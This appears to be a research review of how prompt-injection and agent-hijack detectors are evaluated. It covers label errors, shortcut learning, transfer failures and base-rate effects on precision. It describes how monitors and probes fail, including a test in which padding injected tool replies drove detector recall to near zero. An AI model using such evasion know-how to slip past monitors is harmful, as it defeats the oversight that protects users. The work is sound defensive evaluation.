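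Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, measured label accuracy and duplication in vulnerability datasets. For several datasets, three of the researchers inspected 50 functions labelled as vulnerable and decided by majority vote whether each label was right. For others, the team took accuracy figures from an earlier study that had used a similar method. They also counted how many vulnerable functions in each test set had an exact copy in the training set.

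| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels that were correct | Test functions copied in training |
|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE | 24% | 0.6% |
| BigVul | 25% | 12.7% |
| CVEFixes | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 3.3% |
| PrimeVul | 86% or 92%, by labelling method | 0% |

CodeXGLUE had the worst labels even though people had helped to make them. Its annotators often misjudged which changes were related to security, and the same rule then labelled every function in the changes they selected. Duplicates had been removed from DiverseVul, but the method missed copies that differed only in spacing. Careful manual labelling worked for SVEN, a dataset whose labels were 94 percent accurate, but SVEN has only about 1,600 functions and covers nine types of flaw.

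A third problem with the older datasets was that their builders, or the researchers who used them, split the functions at random into training and test sets. A detector could therefore be trained on flaws found in one year and tested on flaws from an earlier year, whereas in real use it could learn only from flaws that had already been found.

PrimeVul, which Ding and colleagues built to correct these faults, contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones. One of its labelling methods marks a function as vulnerable only if the security fix changed that function and no others. The other checks the function against an expert description of the flaw. Ding and colleagues also removed duplicates and put older code in the training set and newer code in the test set. They assessed the accuracy of PrimeVul's labels themselves, so an independent assessment would be more convincing.

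StarCoder2, an open code model with seven billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68.26 percent on BigVul and 3.09 percent on PrimeVul. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. PrimeVul changed the labels, the handling of duplicates and the split at once, so these two scores can't show how much each change contributed to the drop. F1 also depends on the share of functions that are vulnerable, which may account for some of the gap.

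A second test, by Ding and colleagues, is easier to interpret. They paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version, which is often almost identical, and asked models to tell them apart. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, did no better than random guessing. A model that had only learned what risky code tends to look like would fail this test because both versions look risky, which makes the repaired function in effect a hard negative. The result applies to models available in early 2024 and doesn't show what models in 2026 can do.

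PrimeVul has since become a common benchmark, and later studies have adopted its precautions. *VulInstruct* (2025) tests a detector on 838 of the paired functions. The detector consults a store of knowledge about past flaws, drawn partly from 1,338 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, all disclosed before the test period began. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) first runs each detector on the dataset its developers had used, to see whether the published score can be reproduced, and then runs all of them on PrimeVul's pairs. The second test matters because each detector's developers had chosen the first dataset.

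Half of the functions in the paired test are vulnerable, compared with about 3 percent of the full PrimeVul collection, so a programmer could not use even an excellent score on the pairs to estimate how many false alarms to expect from a whole project.

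## Why do detectors that do well on one dataset fail on another?

Suppose a developer trains a malicious-prompt detector on a set of jailbreaks, which are all attacks, and the Enron emails, which are all harmless. The detector could label every example correctly by recognising office email, without learning anything about attacks. It might then flag a user's request for a soup recipe because the request doesn't look like office email.

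Researchers call this shortcut learning. A model learns a cue that separates the classes in its training data but has little to do with what makes a case an attack. The unfamiliar internet addresses in the simulated Air Force traffic were such a cue. Testing the detector on more jailbreaks and more Enron emails won't expose its shortcut, because the shortcut works just as well on them.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each activation probe on one malicious dataset and one harmless one. Each probe correctly labelled more than 98 percent of new cases from the same two datasets. On malicious datasets they had not been trained on, probes across seven models caught between 0.4 and 43.4 percent of the requests in AdvBench, and at most 30.5 percent of those in HarmBench.

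To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded them so that they no longer followed the phrasing of the malicious prompts, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 percent as harmless. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained an alarming word, such as "How to kill a Python process".

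A much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases got 84 to 100 percent of cases right when the test data came from the same sources as the training data. A high score on that kind of test therefore doesn't show that a detector recognises harm. Still, training on only two datasets puts any detector at a disadvantage, because almost any difference between them predicts the label. More varied training data might leave fewer easy cues.

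### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin used far more varied data, collecting 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. The datasets include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool replies, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary prompts. He merged two very similar password datasets, which left 17. Six contain only attacks, five only harmless prompts, and six both. His main detector is a logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message.

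He tested it in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. For nearly every test prompt, the training data then includes other prompts from the same dataset. A leave-one-dataset-out test instead tests on each dataset in turn after training on all the others.

The AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. In other words, a random harmless prompt outscored a random attack about once in 250 comparisons in cross-validation, but about once in 11 when the detector had never seen the dataset. Three other models showed the same pattern:

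| Model that supplied the activations | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points (the rounded scores for the smallest Qwen model imply slightly more). The four detectors' cross-validation scores are about equal, so they don't show that two of the detectors do much worse on unfamiliar data. The official test sets for six of the datasets don't show this either. The Llama detector scored 0.997 on them because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts.

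The drop varied greatly between datasets. On one collection of jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, accuracy was 94.5 percent when the detector had trained on other prompts from the collection and 69.1 percent when it had not. On another collection, it fell only from 97.9 to 96.7 percent. The base model also mattered. The Llama detector caught 98.9 percent of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections planted in tool replies, while the detector built on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

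A leave-one-dataset-out test can also be too lenient. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. The detector's accuracy on the two together was 71.1 percent when Fomin left one at a time out of training, but 44.6 percent when he left out the whole category. Training on either dataset had evidently helped with the other, so a developer whose datasets are very similar will still get an inflated score.

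Part of the gap in overall AUROC may come from pooling scores from 17 separately trained detectors, because a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. But the detector also ranked prompts badly within some datasets. On BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables, the AUROC was only 0.655.

Eleven of the datasets have only one kind of label, so a detector that recognises one of these datasets can label its prompts correctly. To check whether this explained the gap, Fomin recalculated it on five datasets with both kinds of label and still found a weighted gap of 12.5 points. He left out BIPIA because 95 percent of its prompts are malicious. Including it would have raised the gap to 41.1 points, so leaving it out did not inflate the result.

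Single-label datasets therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, this check would not rule out shortcuts within a mixed dataset, which can arise if, for example, its builder took the attacks from one website and the harmless prompts from another.

### Do the shortcuts explain the gap?

Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from. It was right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of them active at once. Accuracy was 89.1 percent on the raw activations, which his main detector uses. Both the features and the raw activations therefore contained information that a detector could use as a shortcut.

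Establishing whether the detectors relied on it is harder. For a detector built on the autoencoder's features, Fomin recorded how each feature's weight changed as he left out each dataset in turn. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign when some dataset was missing, and he calls these shortcuts. That 28 percent share depends on the cut-off, and others he tried gave 14 and 56 percent.

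He then removed all 14 features, and the average AUROC on the mixed datasets hardly changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carried much the same information, so he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, go further and say the shortcuts don't account for the gap. That seems too strong, because if several features carry the same cue, removing a few of them can't show how much the cue matters.

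In a more informative experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best distinguished the datasets. If these directions had carried only shortcuts, the detector should have done better on unfamiliar datasets. It did 1.75 points worse, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Results on individual datasets changed much more, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on emails from the LLMail-Inject contest and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset seems to help identify attacks too, so a developer can't simply delete it.

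This was one of seven attempted fixes. The others included training the detector to hide which dataset a prompt came from, giving small datasets more weight, balancing the kinds of attack, and deleting shortcut features. The best of them gained 0.7 points. Fomin tried a reasonable range of settings but not every one, so a better-tuned version might gain more.

David and Fomin later found an improvement, though they don't claim to have closed the gap. They added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its answer by classifying the message, and they read the activations at the end of that instruction. In leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 datasets, this raised one model's average AUROC by almost four points, and it helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", with no explanation of either, worked about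 as well as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign". These gains can't be subtracted from the earlier gap, because they calculated AUROC by comparing each dataset's attacks with one shared pool of harmless prompts.

David and Fomin both work at Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents. The main finding doesn't obviously serve the company's interest, because it lowers the score of Fomin's own detector. His comparisons with other companies' products need more care. In his list of contributions, Fomin says the probe beats PromptGuard 2 on injections hidden in outside material when both have the same false-positive rate. But in his detailed results, PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3 percent of these attacks and the probe caught 20.5 percent, at a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent. The probe did beat LlamaGuard, by 60.4 to 27.4 percent at a false-positive rate of 3.0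 percent. The code is public, so other researchers can check the gap and the comparisons.

### What happens when an agent gets new tools

Detectors that read an agent's trace face a further problem, because organisations keep giving their agents new tools. Abbasi and colleagues studied this with detectors that they trained on AgentDrift's synthetic sessions. Three of them are simple:

- The behaviour detector uses ten features of a session, such as the number of steps and the average length of the tools' replies, and no tool names.
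- The combined detector uses the same ten features and counts how often the agent called each known tool.
- The sequence detector is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten features.

On AgentDrift's ordinary test set, where every tool had also appeared in training, the sequence detector did best (AUROC 0.936), followed by the combined detector (0.879) and the behaviour detector (0.830). Abbasi and colleagues then hid a random share of the tool names at test time to imitate an agent with new tools. They define tool coverage as the share of tool calls that still involve a known tool.

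At 48 percent coverage, the combined detector's AUROC was 0.825, and it no longer outperformed the behaviour detector. The sequence detector lost its lead over the combined detector somewhere between 78 and 48 percent coverage. With no known tools, the order was reversed. The behaviour detector was still at 0.830, while the combined detector had fallen to 0.787 and the sequence detector to 0.674.

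Both detectors that did worse were given inputs that their training had not covered. If a session contains no known tool, all of the combined detector's tool counts are zero. The detector then adds the same amount to every such session's score, which pushes them all towards "attack", and its false-positive rate rose from 19 to 66 percent. Adding a constant doesn't change how the sessions rank, so the ranking depends only on the ten behavioural features. Training had set the weights of these features to work alongside the tool counts, and they do worse without them.

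The sequence detector replaces every unfamiliar tool with a single "unknown" symbol. No training session contained that symbol, so the network never learned how to interpret it. The detector's false-positive rate rose from 4.5 to 74 percent.

A simple remedy is to replace about one in five tool names with the "unknown" symbol during training. The sequence detector then scored 0.943 with every tool known, which was no worse than before, and 0.794 with none known, which was a large improvement but still below the behaviour detector's score.

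A tougher test held out each of AgentDrift's five domains in turn. The domains share no tools, so both the kind of work and the tools were new to the detectors. In all five, the behaviour detector ranked first, the combined detector second and the sequence detector last. The sequence detector had the best score on the ordinary test, so a security team choosing by that score would have picked the worst of the three for a new domain.

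It is unclear how often this would happen elsewhere. Few organisations replace all their tools at once. When Abbasi and colleagues ran a similar test on AgentDojo's recorded runs, the combined detector did not consistently do worse than the behaviour detector. They also call the reversal between the sequence and combined detectors exploratory, because they had not predicted it in their analysis plan.

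The behaviour detector also relies on a shortcut, mainly the average length of the tools' replies, which tend to be shorter in AgentDrift's attacked sessions. Even the harmless steps of those sessions are short, so the pattern probably comes from the generator. An attacker can also change the length of the replies. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each injected reply, the combined detector's recall fell from 77 to 3 percent, and the sequence detector's fell from 68 percent to zero. They did not test whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent.

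### From synthetic sessions to recorded runs

Abbasi and colleagues next tested the AgentDrift-trained detectors on runs from AgentDojo. The runs came from five models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, working without any defence. An attack had succeeded in 2,294 of them, and 392 contained no attack. The researchers set aside another 4,987 runs in which an attack had failed.

They added two detectors that read text. The step-reading detector turns the text of each step into numbers that represent its meaning, then feeds them to a small neural network. It reconstructs *DriftNet* (2026), which AgentDrift trained and tested on its own dataset. The word-count detector is much cruder: a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the whole session, including any injected text.

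For comparison, the team also trained each design on AgentDojo runs and tested it on AgentDojo runs with different user tasks. The table gives the AUROC in all three settings.

| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
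| Step-reading | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word-count | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

After training on AgentDrift, none of the five detectors could rank AgentDojo runs better than chance, including the two that were almost perfect on AgentDrift.

The last column shows that the word-count, step-reading and sequence detectors did well on AgentDojo once they had trained on it. They can therefore tell its compromised runs from its harmless ones, so their poor transfer results came from what they had learned from AgentDrift. The cause is less clear for the behaviour detector, which reached only 0.741 even after training on AgentDojo. Its ten features may just be weak on that dataset.

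The step-reading result comes from a reconstruction of DriftNet, whose code and weights were not public, so it is not a direct test of the original. But the reconstruction's F1 on AgentDrift was 0.973, close to DriftNet's published 0.983, so the original might well have the same weakness.

### Giveaway wording in both datasets

The word-count detector's results suggest that a detector can do well on AgentDrift by relying on particular words. It learned from the data which words to use, and reached 0.999. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had concluded that keyword shortcuts could not solve the dataset, because their own crude detector missed nearly half of the attacks. But that detector looked for 26 terms that the two researchers had picked because the terms sounded suspicious.

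The detector's best clue to a harmless session was the token "2026", which has nothing to do with hijacking. It appears in 74 percent of the ordinary harmless training sessions and 85 percent of the failed attacks, but in less than 5 percent of the successful attacks. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the generator used a different template for each category of session, and that many words reveal which template was used.

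Pinjari and Saint-Germain had found some of these patterns themselves. About 29 percent of the injections include an address at the same invented domain, ext-audit.com, and 75 percent of the hard negatives mention $5,000. They attribute this repetition to giving the generator only one worked example per category and to its tendency to reuse patterns. Almost every injection is unique as a string, so a search for exact duplicates would have missed the problem.

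Pinjari and Saint-Germain also found that the fictional users and companies can reveal a session's category, because in four of the five domains most of them appear in only one category. A program that only looked up the user and company in the training data labelled 86 percent of the test sessions correctly. They therefore warn that a good score on the standard split is not evidence of injection detection unless researchers have controlled for this leak.

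Abbasi and colleagues controlled for this by dividing the sessions so that no fictional user and company appeared in both training and test data, and none of the detectors did measurably worse. Masking names or removing digits changed the word-count detector's AUROC by at most 0.001. As with Fomin's 14 features, removing one cue left many others. A developer who fixes one leak in a synthetic dataset therefore can't assume that the remaining score is genuine.

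Detectors can use a simpler clue in AgentDojo's runs, the presence of fixed attack strings. At least one of five such strings appears in 99.6 percent of the compromised runs, 94.7 percent of the runs where the attack failed, and none of the harmless ones. A rule that only searches for these strings separates compromised from harmless runs with an AUROC of 0.998, slightly better than the word-count detector trained on AgentDojo. The rule detects injections but barely separates those the agent obeyed from those it didn't, because the strings are nearly as common in failed attacks.

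Recorded runs can have the same limits as hand-authored attacks. Real models took the actions in AgentDojo, but people wrote the attack text, and the same few phrasings recur in thousands of runs. Recording more models with the same attacks would add new behaviour but no new attack wording. A detector that reads text could therefore score almost perfectly on recorded runs and still miss an attack phrased differently.

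The attackers' goals are limited too. The behaviour, combined and sequence detectors never read the injected text, so they couldn't use the five strings. When the team tested them on goals that had not appeared in training, their scores fell to between 0.645 and 0.719. Apparently they had partly learned to recognise particular goals, for example by a certain sequence of calls, rather than hijacks in general.

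### A monitor that trained on neither dataset

AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, did well on AgentDojo without training on either dataset. Its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its input did not include the injected text, so it could not have matched the fixed strings. The runs must therefore contain other evidence of a hijack, which makes it more likely that the other detectors failed because they were trained on a single dataset.

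On AgentDrift, the monitor scored 0.856 with Llama and 0.817 with Claude, both below the combined detector's 0.879. A comparison on AgentDrift alone would have ranked the monitor behind four of the five trained detectors, all of which failed on AgentDojo.

Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the monitor may transfer because it judges something closer to the behaviour of interest, though they note that their design can't prove this. They fixed their predictions for the monitor before running it, which makes the result more convincing than most of their analyses of the trained detectors, where they already knew roughly what to expect.

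Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo and may have refined them with that benchmark in mind, so the score of 0.930 may be too high. The monitor also relies on informative tool names. When the team hid every name in AgentDrift, the Llama version's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765. A good ranking also doesn't guarantee usable alerts, because most of the Llama version's alerts would be false if 2 percent of sessions contained a successful attack.

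The AgentDojo runs also have confounds. GPT-4o produced 81.3 percent of the compromised runs, so a detector trained on them could score well partly by recognising patterns typical of GPT-4o. This may have inflated the scores within AgentDojo, but it doesn't explain the failed transfer. When the team reweighted the compromised runs to match the mix of models in the harmless ones, the combined detector's transfer score was 0.486, still close to chance, while the monitor's was 0.940.

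The choice of harmless runs also affects detectors' scores. The researchers removed runs with fewer than two tool calls, which excluded 236 harmless runs but only 70 compromised ones. Among the remaining runs, length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.675. When the researchers counted failed attacks as negatives too, the transferred detectors improved to between 0.572 and 0.645, because the detectors trained on AgentDrift gave failed attacks even lower scores than harmless runs.

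AgentDrift and AgentDojo differ in too many ways for the experiment to single out synthetic data as the cause. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift. The tasks, the method of building attacks and the definition of a successful attack also differ. Abbasi and colleagues tested only this pair of datasets, and in only one direction.

A better test would change one of these things at a time. As a step towards this, Pinjari and Saint-Germain propose to expose live agents to injections in a sealed-off environment and label the recordings using AgentDrift's rules, so that the labels would mean the same thing in the synthetic and recorded data.

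## What does a test score say about alerts when attacks are rare?

Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors on AgentDrift sessions, about half of which contain a successful attack. The combined detector had a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192, so about four in five of its alerts were correct. In an organisation where one session in 50 contains a successful attack, the same detector would raise about twelve false alarms for every correct alert, even if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

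### Calculating precision

Precision follows from the prevalence of attacks, the recall and the false-positive rate:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are attacks and set off an alert. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and set off an alert. When half the sessions are attacks, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.771, or 0.386, and false alarms add 0.5 × 0.192, or 0.096, to the denominator. Precision is therefore 0.386 ÷ 0.482, or 0.80. When 2 percent are attacks, the numerator falls to 0.015 and the false alarms rise to 0.188, so precision is 0.076. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 sessions.

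| Share of sessions that are attacks | Attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 386 | 96 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 100 | 77 | 173 | 0.31 |
| 2% | 20 | 15 | 188 | 0.076 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.8 | 192 | 0.004 |

Axelsson set out this problem for intrusion detection systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. His first example is a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

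Axelsson then imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day and ten records per event, so two of every 100,000 events were intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real. Recall mattered much less, since lowering it from 100 to 70 percent at the 1-in-100,000 rate reduced precision only from 66 to 58 percent.

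The formula also gives the highest false-positive rate at which at least half the alerts are real, which is recall × prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence). The combined detector's false-positive rate was 19.2 percent, but this limit is 1.6 percent when 2 percent of sessions are attacks and 0.08 percent when 0.1 percent are.

Axelsson believed that most people would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time, but his evidence came from power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. Half is therefore only a rough threshold. A detector with low precision can also be useful as a first filter. At 2 percent prevalence, the combined detector would flag about 203 of 1,000 sessions, including 15 of the 20 attacks, and a slower, more accurate check could then examine those 203. If the detector blocked sessions automatically, however, it would stop about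 188 harmless ones.

A false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as a step or a session. The monitor AlignmentCheck examines each step of a session and flags the session if it flags any step. If such a monitor wrongly flagged 1 percent of steps, independently, it would flag almost 10 percent of harmless ten-step sessions. The per-step rate therefore looks much better than the per-session rate an analyst would experience.

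### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so the combined detector's AUROC is 0.879 in every row of the table above. AUROC averages recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 100 percent. At 2 percent prevalence, even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of about 2 percent or less for at least half its alerts to be real, so nearly all of that average comes from thresholds that would produce mostly false alarms.

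The two versions of the monitor had almost identical AUROCs on AgentDojo's recorded runs but very different false alarm rates. When Abbasi and colleagues applied the monitor's own rule for raising an alert, the version with the open Llama model flagged 17.3 percent of harmless runs, and the version with the commercial Claude model flagged 3.8 percent. Both caught about nine in ten of the compromised runs.

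| Monitor | Precision on AgentDojo, at 2% prevalence | Precision on AgentDrift, at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| With Llama 3.3 70B | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| With Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.320 | 0.054 |

The Claude version's advantage is uncertain. It flagged only about 15 of AgentDojo's 392 harmless runs, and the 95 percent interval around its precision is 0.203 to 0.591. Some of its flags were refusals to answer, which the monitor counts as alerts. On AgentDrift it flagged 31.3 percent of harmless sessions and did worse than the Llama version. Before running the monitor, the researchers predicted that the upper end of the interval would be below 0.5 on both benchmarks, which was true for the Llama version but not for the Claude version.

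### Test sets can't supply the prevalence

The people who build a test set decide how many attacks it contains. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of each test set that contained both classes, and no evaluation varied the share. These proportions are sensible for measuring recall and the false-positive rate, because each needs plenty of cases, but they don't show how often attacks occur in use.

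Recorded runs don't solve this. Although the models' behavior in the AgentDojo runs was real, researchers chose how often to attack them, and they ran far more attacks than harmless tasks. As a result, 85 percent of the scored sessions were compromised. At that share, the Llama version of the monitor would have a precision of about 0.97, ten times its precision when 2 percent of sessions are compromised.

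The 2 percent figure is an illustration too. Abbasi and colleagues calculated results for prevalences between 1 and 10 percent, and the size of their test sets determined the lower limit. Axelsson made an earlier version of the same argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), where he called his own probabilities subjective and said that future work had to measure them. Counts of injections on the open web don't directly supply the missing rate, because they are per page and a security team needs a rate per session. An agent may read many pages or none in a session, and many injections fail.

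### Which harmless cases?

The formula assumes that the detector flags harmless sessions as often in use as in the test. Whether it does depends on which harmless sessions the test's builder included. The combined detector flagged 11.8 percent of AgentDrift's ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7 percent of its hard negatives. Hard negatives made up 27 percent of the harmless sessions in the test, which put the overall false-positive rate at 19.2 percent.

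With the prevalence fixed at 2 percent, Abbasi and colleagues calculated three precisions for the same detector at the same threshold:

| Harmless sessions used | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| The test's mixture | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.387 | 0.039 |

Precision varies threefold depending on the mixture of harmless cases. If that mixture stayed as it was in the test, the prevalence would have to rise from about 1 to 3.2 percent to change precision as much. So a study that states the prevalence but doesn't describe its harmless cases leaves out something about as important.

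None of the three mixtures is necessarily right, because a hospital's agent and a software company's agent will meet different shares of innocent emails that mention passwords, payments or outside addresses. Hard negatives are useful for revealing a weakness, but adding more of them to the test lowers the detector's measured precision without showing how common they are in practice.

The calculation above leaves out failed attacks. The combined detector flagged 21.8 percent of them, so a system whose agent resists most injections would produce many of these alerts.

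### Testing at a fixed false-positive rate

Some studies first choose a false-positive rate that users might tolerate, then report the recall at that rate. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) did this for prompt-injection detectors in *PromptShield*, citing the base-rate problem. Their test set has about 24,000 prompts, made up of ordinary chat messages and requests in which an application combines its own instructions with outside text. Injections appear only in the application requests.

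They compared their detector, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the task, with five older detectors. The table includes two of the five, InjecGuard and Meta's PromptGuard.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

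PromptGuard had the best AUROC of the older detectors, but InjecGuard caught more attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better at low false-positive rates, although PromptGuard caught more at 0.1 percent in their own results.

PromptShield's large lead calls for some caution because its training data included injections built with the same four techniques as many of the test injections, although the wording and underlying tasks differed. The older detectors had no such training. Meta had reported 71 percent recall for PromptGuard at a 1 percent false-positive rate on its own test data, so recall at a fixed false-positive rate still depends heavily on the test set.

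The choice of harmless data also affects the measured false-alarm rate. Jacob and colleagues trained a second version of their detector without chat messages and set its threshold to flag 0.05 percent of harmless application requests. It flagged 0.32 percent of chat messages, more than six times that rate. The version trained on both kinds flagged 0.06 percent. However, the researchers had removed any message from LMSYS-Chat-1M that a moderation model rated even slightly likely to be toxic. Real users send rude and harmful messages that are not prompt injections, and the test provides little evidence of how often the detector would flag them.

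Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that the best detector depends on both the test set and the measure. They trained detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on four sets. Their main overall measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts. On every set, the model with the best macro-F1 caught fewer attacks at a 1 percent false-positive rate than another model did:

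| Test set | Harmless prompts | Best macro-F1, and its recall at 1% | A model with better recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 40 | RoBERTa with rules, 56.3% | DeBERTa, 74.4% |
| New harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 384 | DeBERTa, 33.7% | RoBERTa with rules, 45.6% |
| New injections and harmless look-alikes | 339 | Word counts, 23.2% | DeBERTa, 35.2% |
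| A standard set of injections | 1,993 | Text embeddings with rules, 6.3% | RoBERTa with rules, 11.8% |

RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models that the researchers trained as classifiers. The rules check for signs such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The figures are averages over three training runs, which sometimes differed a lot. For example, DeBERTa's recall of 35.2 percent on the look-alikes has a standard deviation of 19 points.

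They also tested LLM Guard, a security product that uses a public classifier from ProtectAI. On the standard injections, it had the best recall of the models they compared at false-positive rates of 1 and 5 percent. On the set with look-alikes, it caught none of the 339 attacks at 1 percent and apparently just one at 5 percent. Jacob and colleagues had found that the same classifier had a recall of 2 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

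With small test sets, these tests can't use very strict limits on false positives. A 1 percent limit allows no false alarms in a set of 40 harmless prompts and three in a set of 339. None of the four sets could support a useful estimate at 0.05 percent. Yet even 1 percent may be too lenient. At that false-positive rate and with DeBERTa's recall on the look-alikes, precision would be about 0.42 if 2 percent of prompts were attacks, but only 0.03 if 0.1 percent were.

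In both studies, the researchers chose the low-false-positive thresholds using scores on the test data. Nobody can do that for a deployed tool, because its threshold has to be set before the traffic arrives. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. When Abbasi and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance, their step-reading detector had a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent on AgentDrift's ordinary test set. In three of the five domains held out of training, the rate rose to between 4.6 and 10.6 percent. In the other two, recall fell to 34.5 and 62.0 percent.

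### What to report when the prevalence is unknown

If a study reports recall and the false-positive rate separately, readers who don't know the true prevalence can put both into the formula with any prevalence they find plausible. A study that reports only accuracy, F1 or precision gives a figure that depends on the share of attacks in its test set. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend reporting a separate false-positive rate for each kind of harmless case, so that readers can weight the rates by their own mix of cases.

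A study can do some of this work by calculating precision for a range of attack rates. Applied to PromptShield's published results, the formula gives:

| False-positive rate | Recall | Precision if 10% are attacks | If 1% are | If 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

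If one prompt in ten is an attack, the most lenient threshold is probably the best choice. If one in a thousand is an attack, even the strictest threshold produces slightly more false alarms than correct ones, and it misses over half the attacks.

Researchers can use the formula to account for a low prevalence without discarding attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacks in an earlier version of their study, the interval around one of their main results was about two and a half times as wide as when they kept every attack and used the formula.

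A security team can also estimate a detector's false-positive rate from its own unlabelled traffic. When attacks are rare, almost all alerts are false, so the share of sessions that the detector flags is close to its false-positive rate. At 2 percent prevalence, the combined detector would flag about 20.3 percent of sessions, compared with a false-positive rate of 19.2 percent. The team could then raise the threshold until the number of alerts is manageable. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from each new domain, and the combined detector's false-positive rate fell from 50–72 percent to 22–31 percent. But when they applied the method to the sequence detector at 2 percent prevalence, its recall fell to 12–27 percent.

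## How many trials does a claim need?

A developer writes 20 attack emails by hand, and her detector catches 19 of them. Its recall on those emails is exactly 95 percent. To claim that it would catch about 95 percent of similar emails, she has to account for chance. A detector with a true recall of 80 percent would catch at least 19 out of 20 about 7 percent of the time.

### The interval around 19 out of 20

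A confidence interval is the range of true recalls that are reasonably compatible with a result. Clopper and Pearson published the exact method for calculating one in 1934. For a detector that catches 19 of 20 attacks, the lower end is 75.1 percent, the recall at which it would catch 19 or more only 2.5 percent of the time. The upper end is 99.9 percent, the recall at which it would catch 19 or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. Across many fresh random samples, at least 95 percent of intervals calculated this way would contain the true recall.

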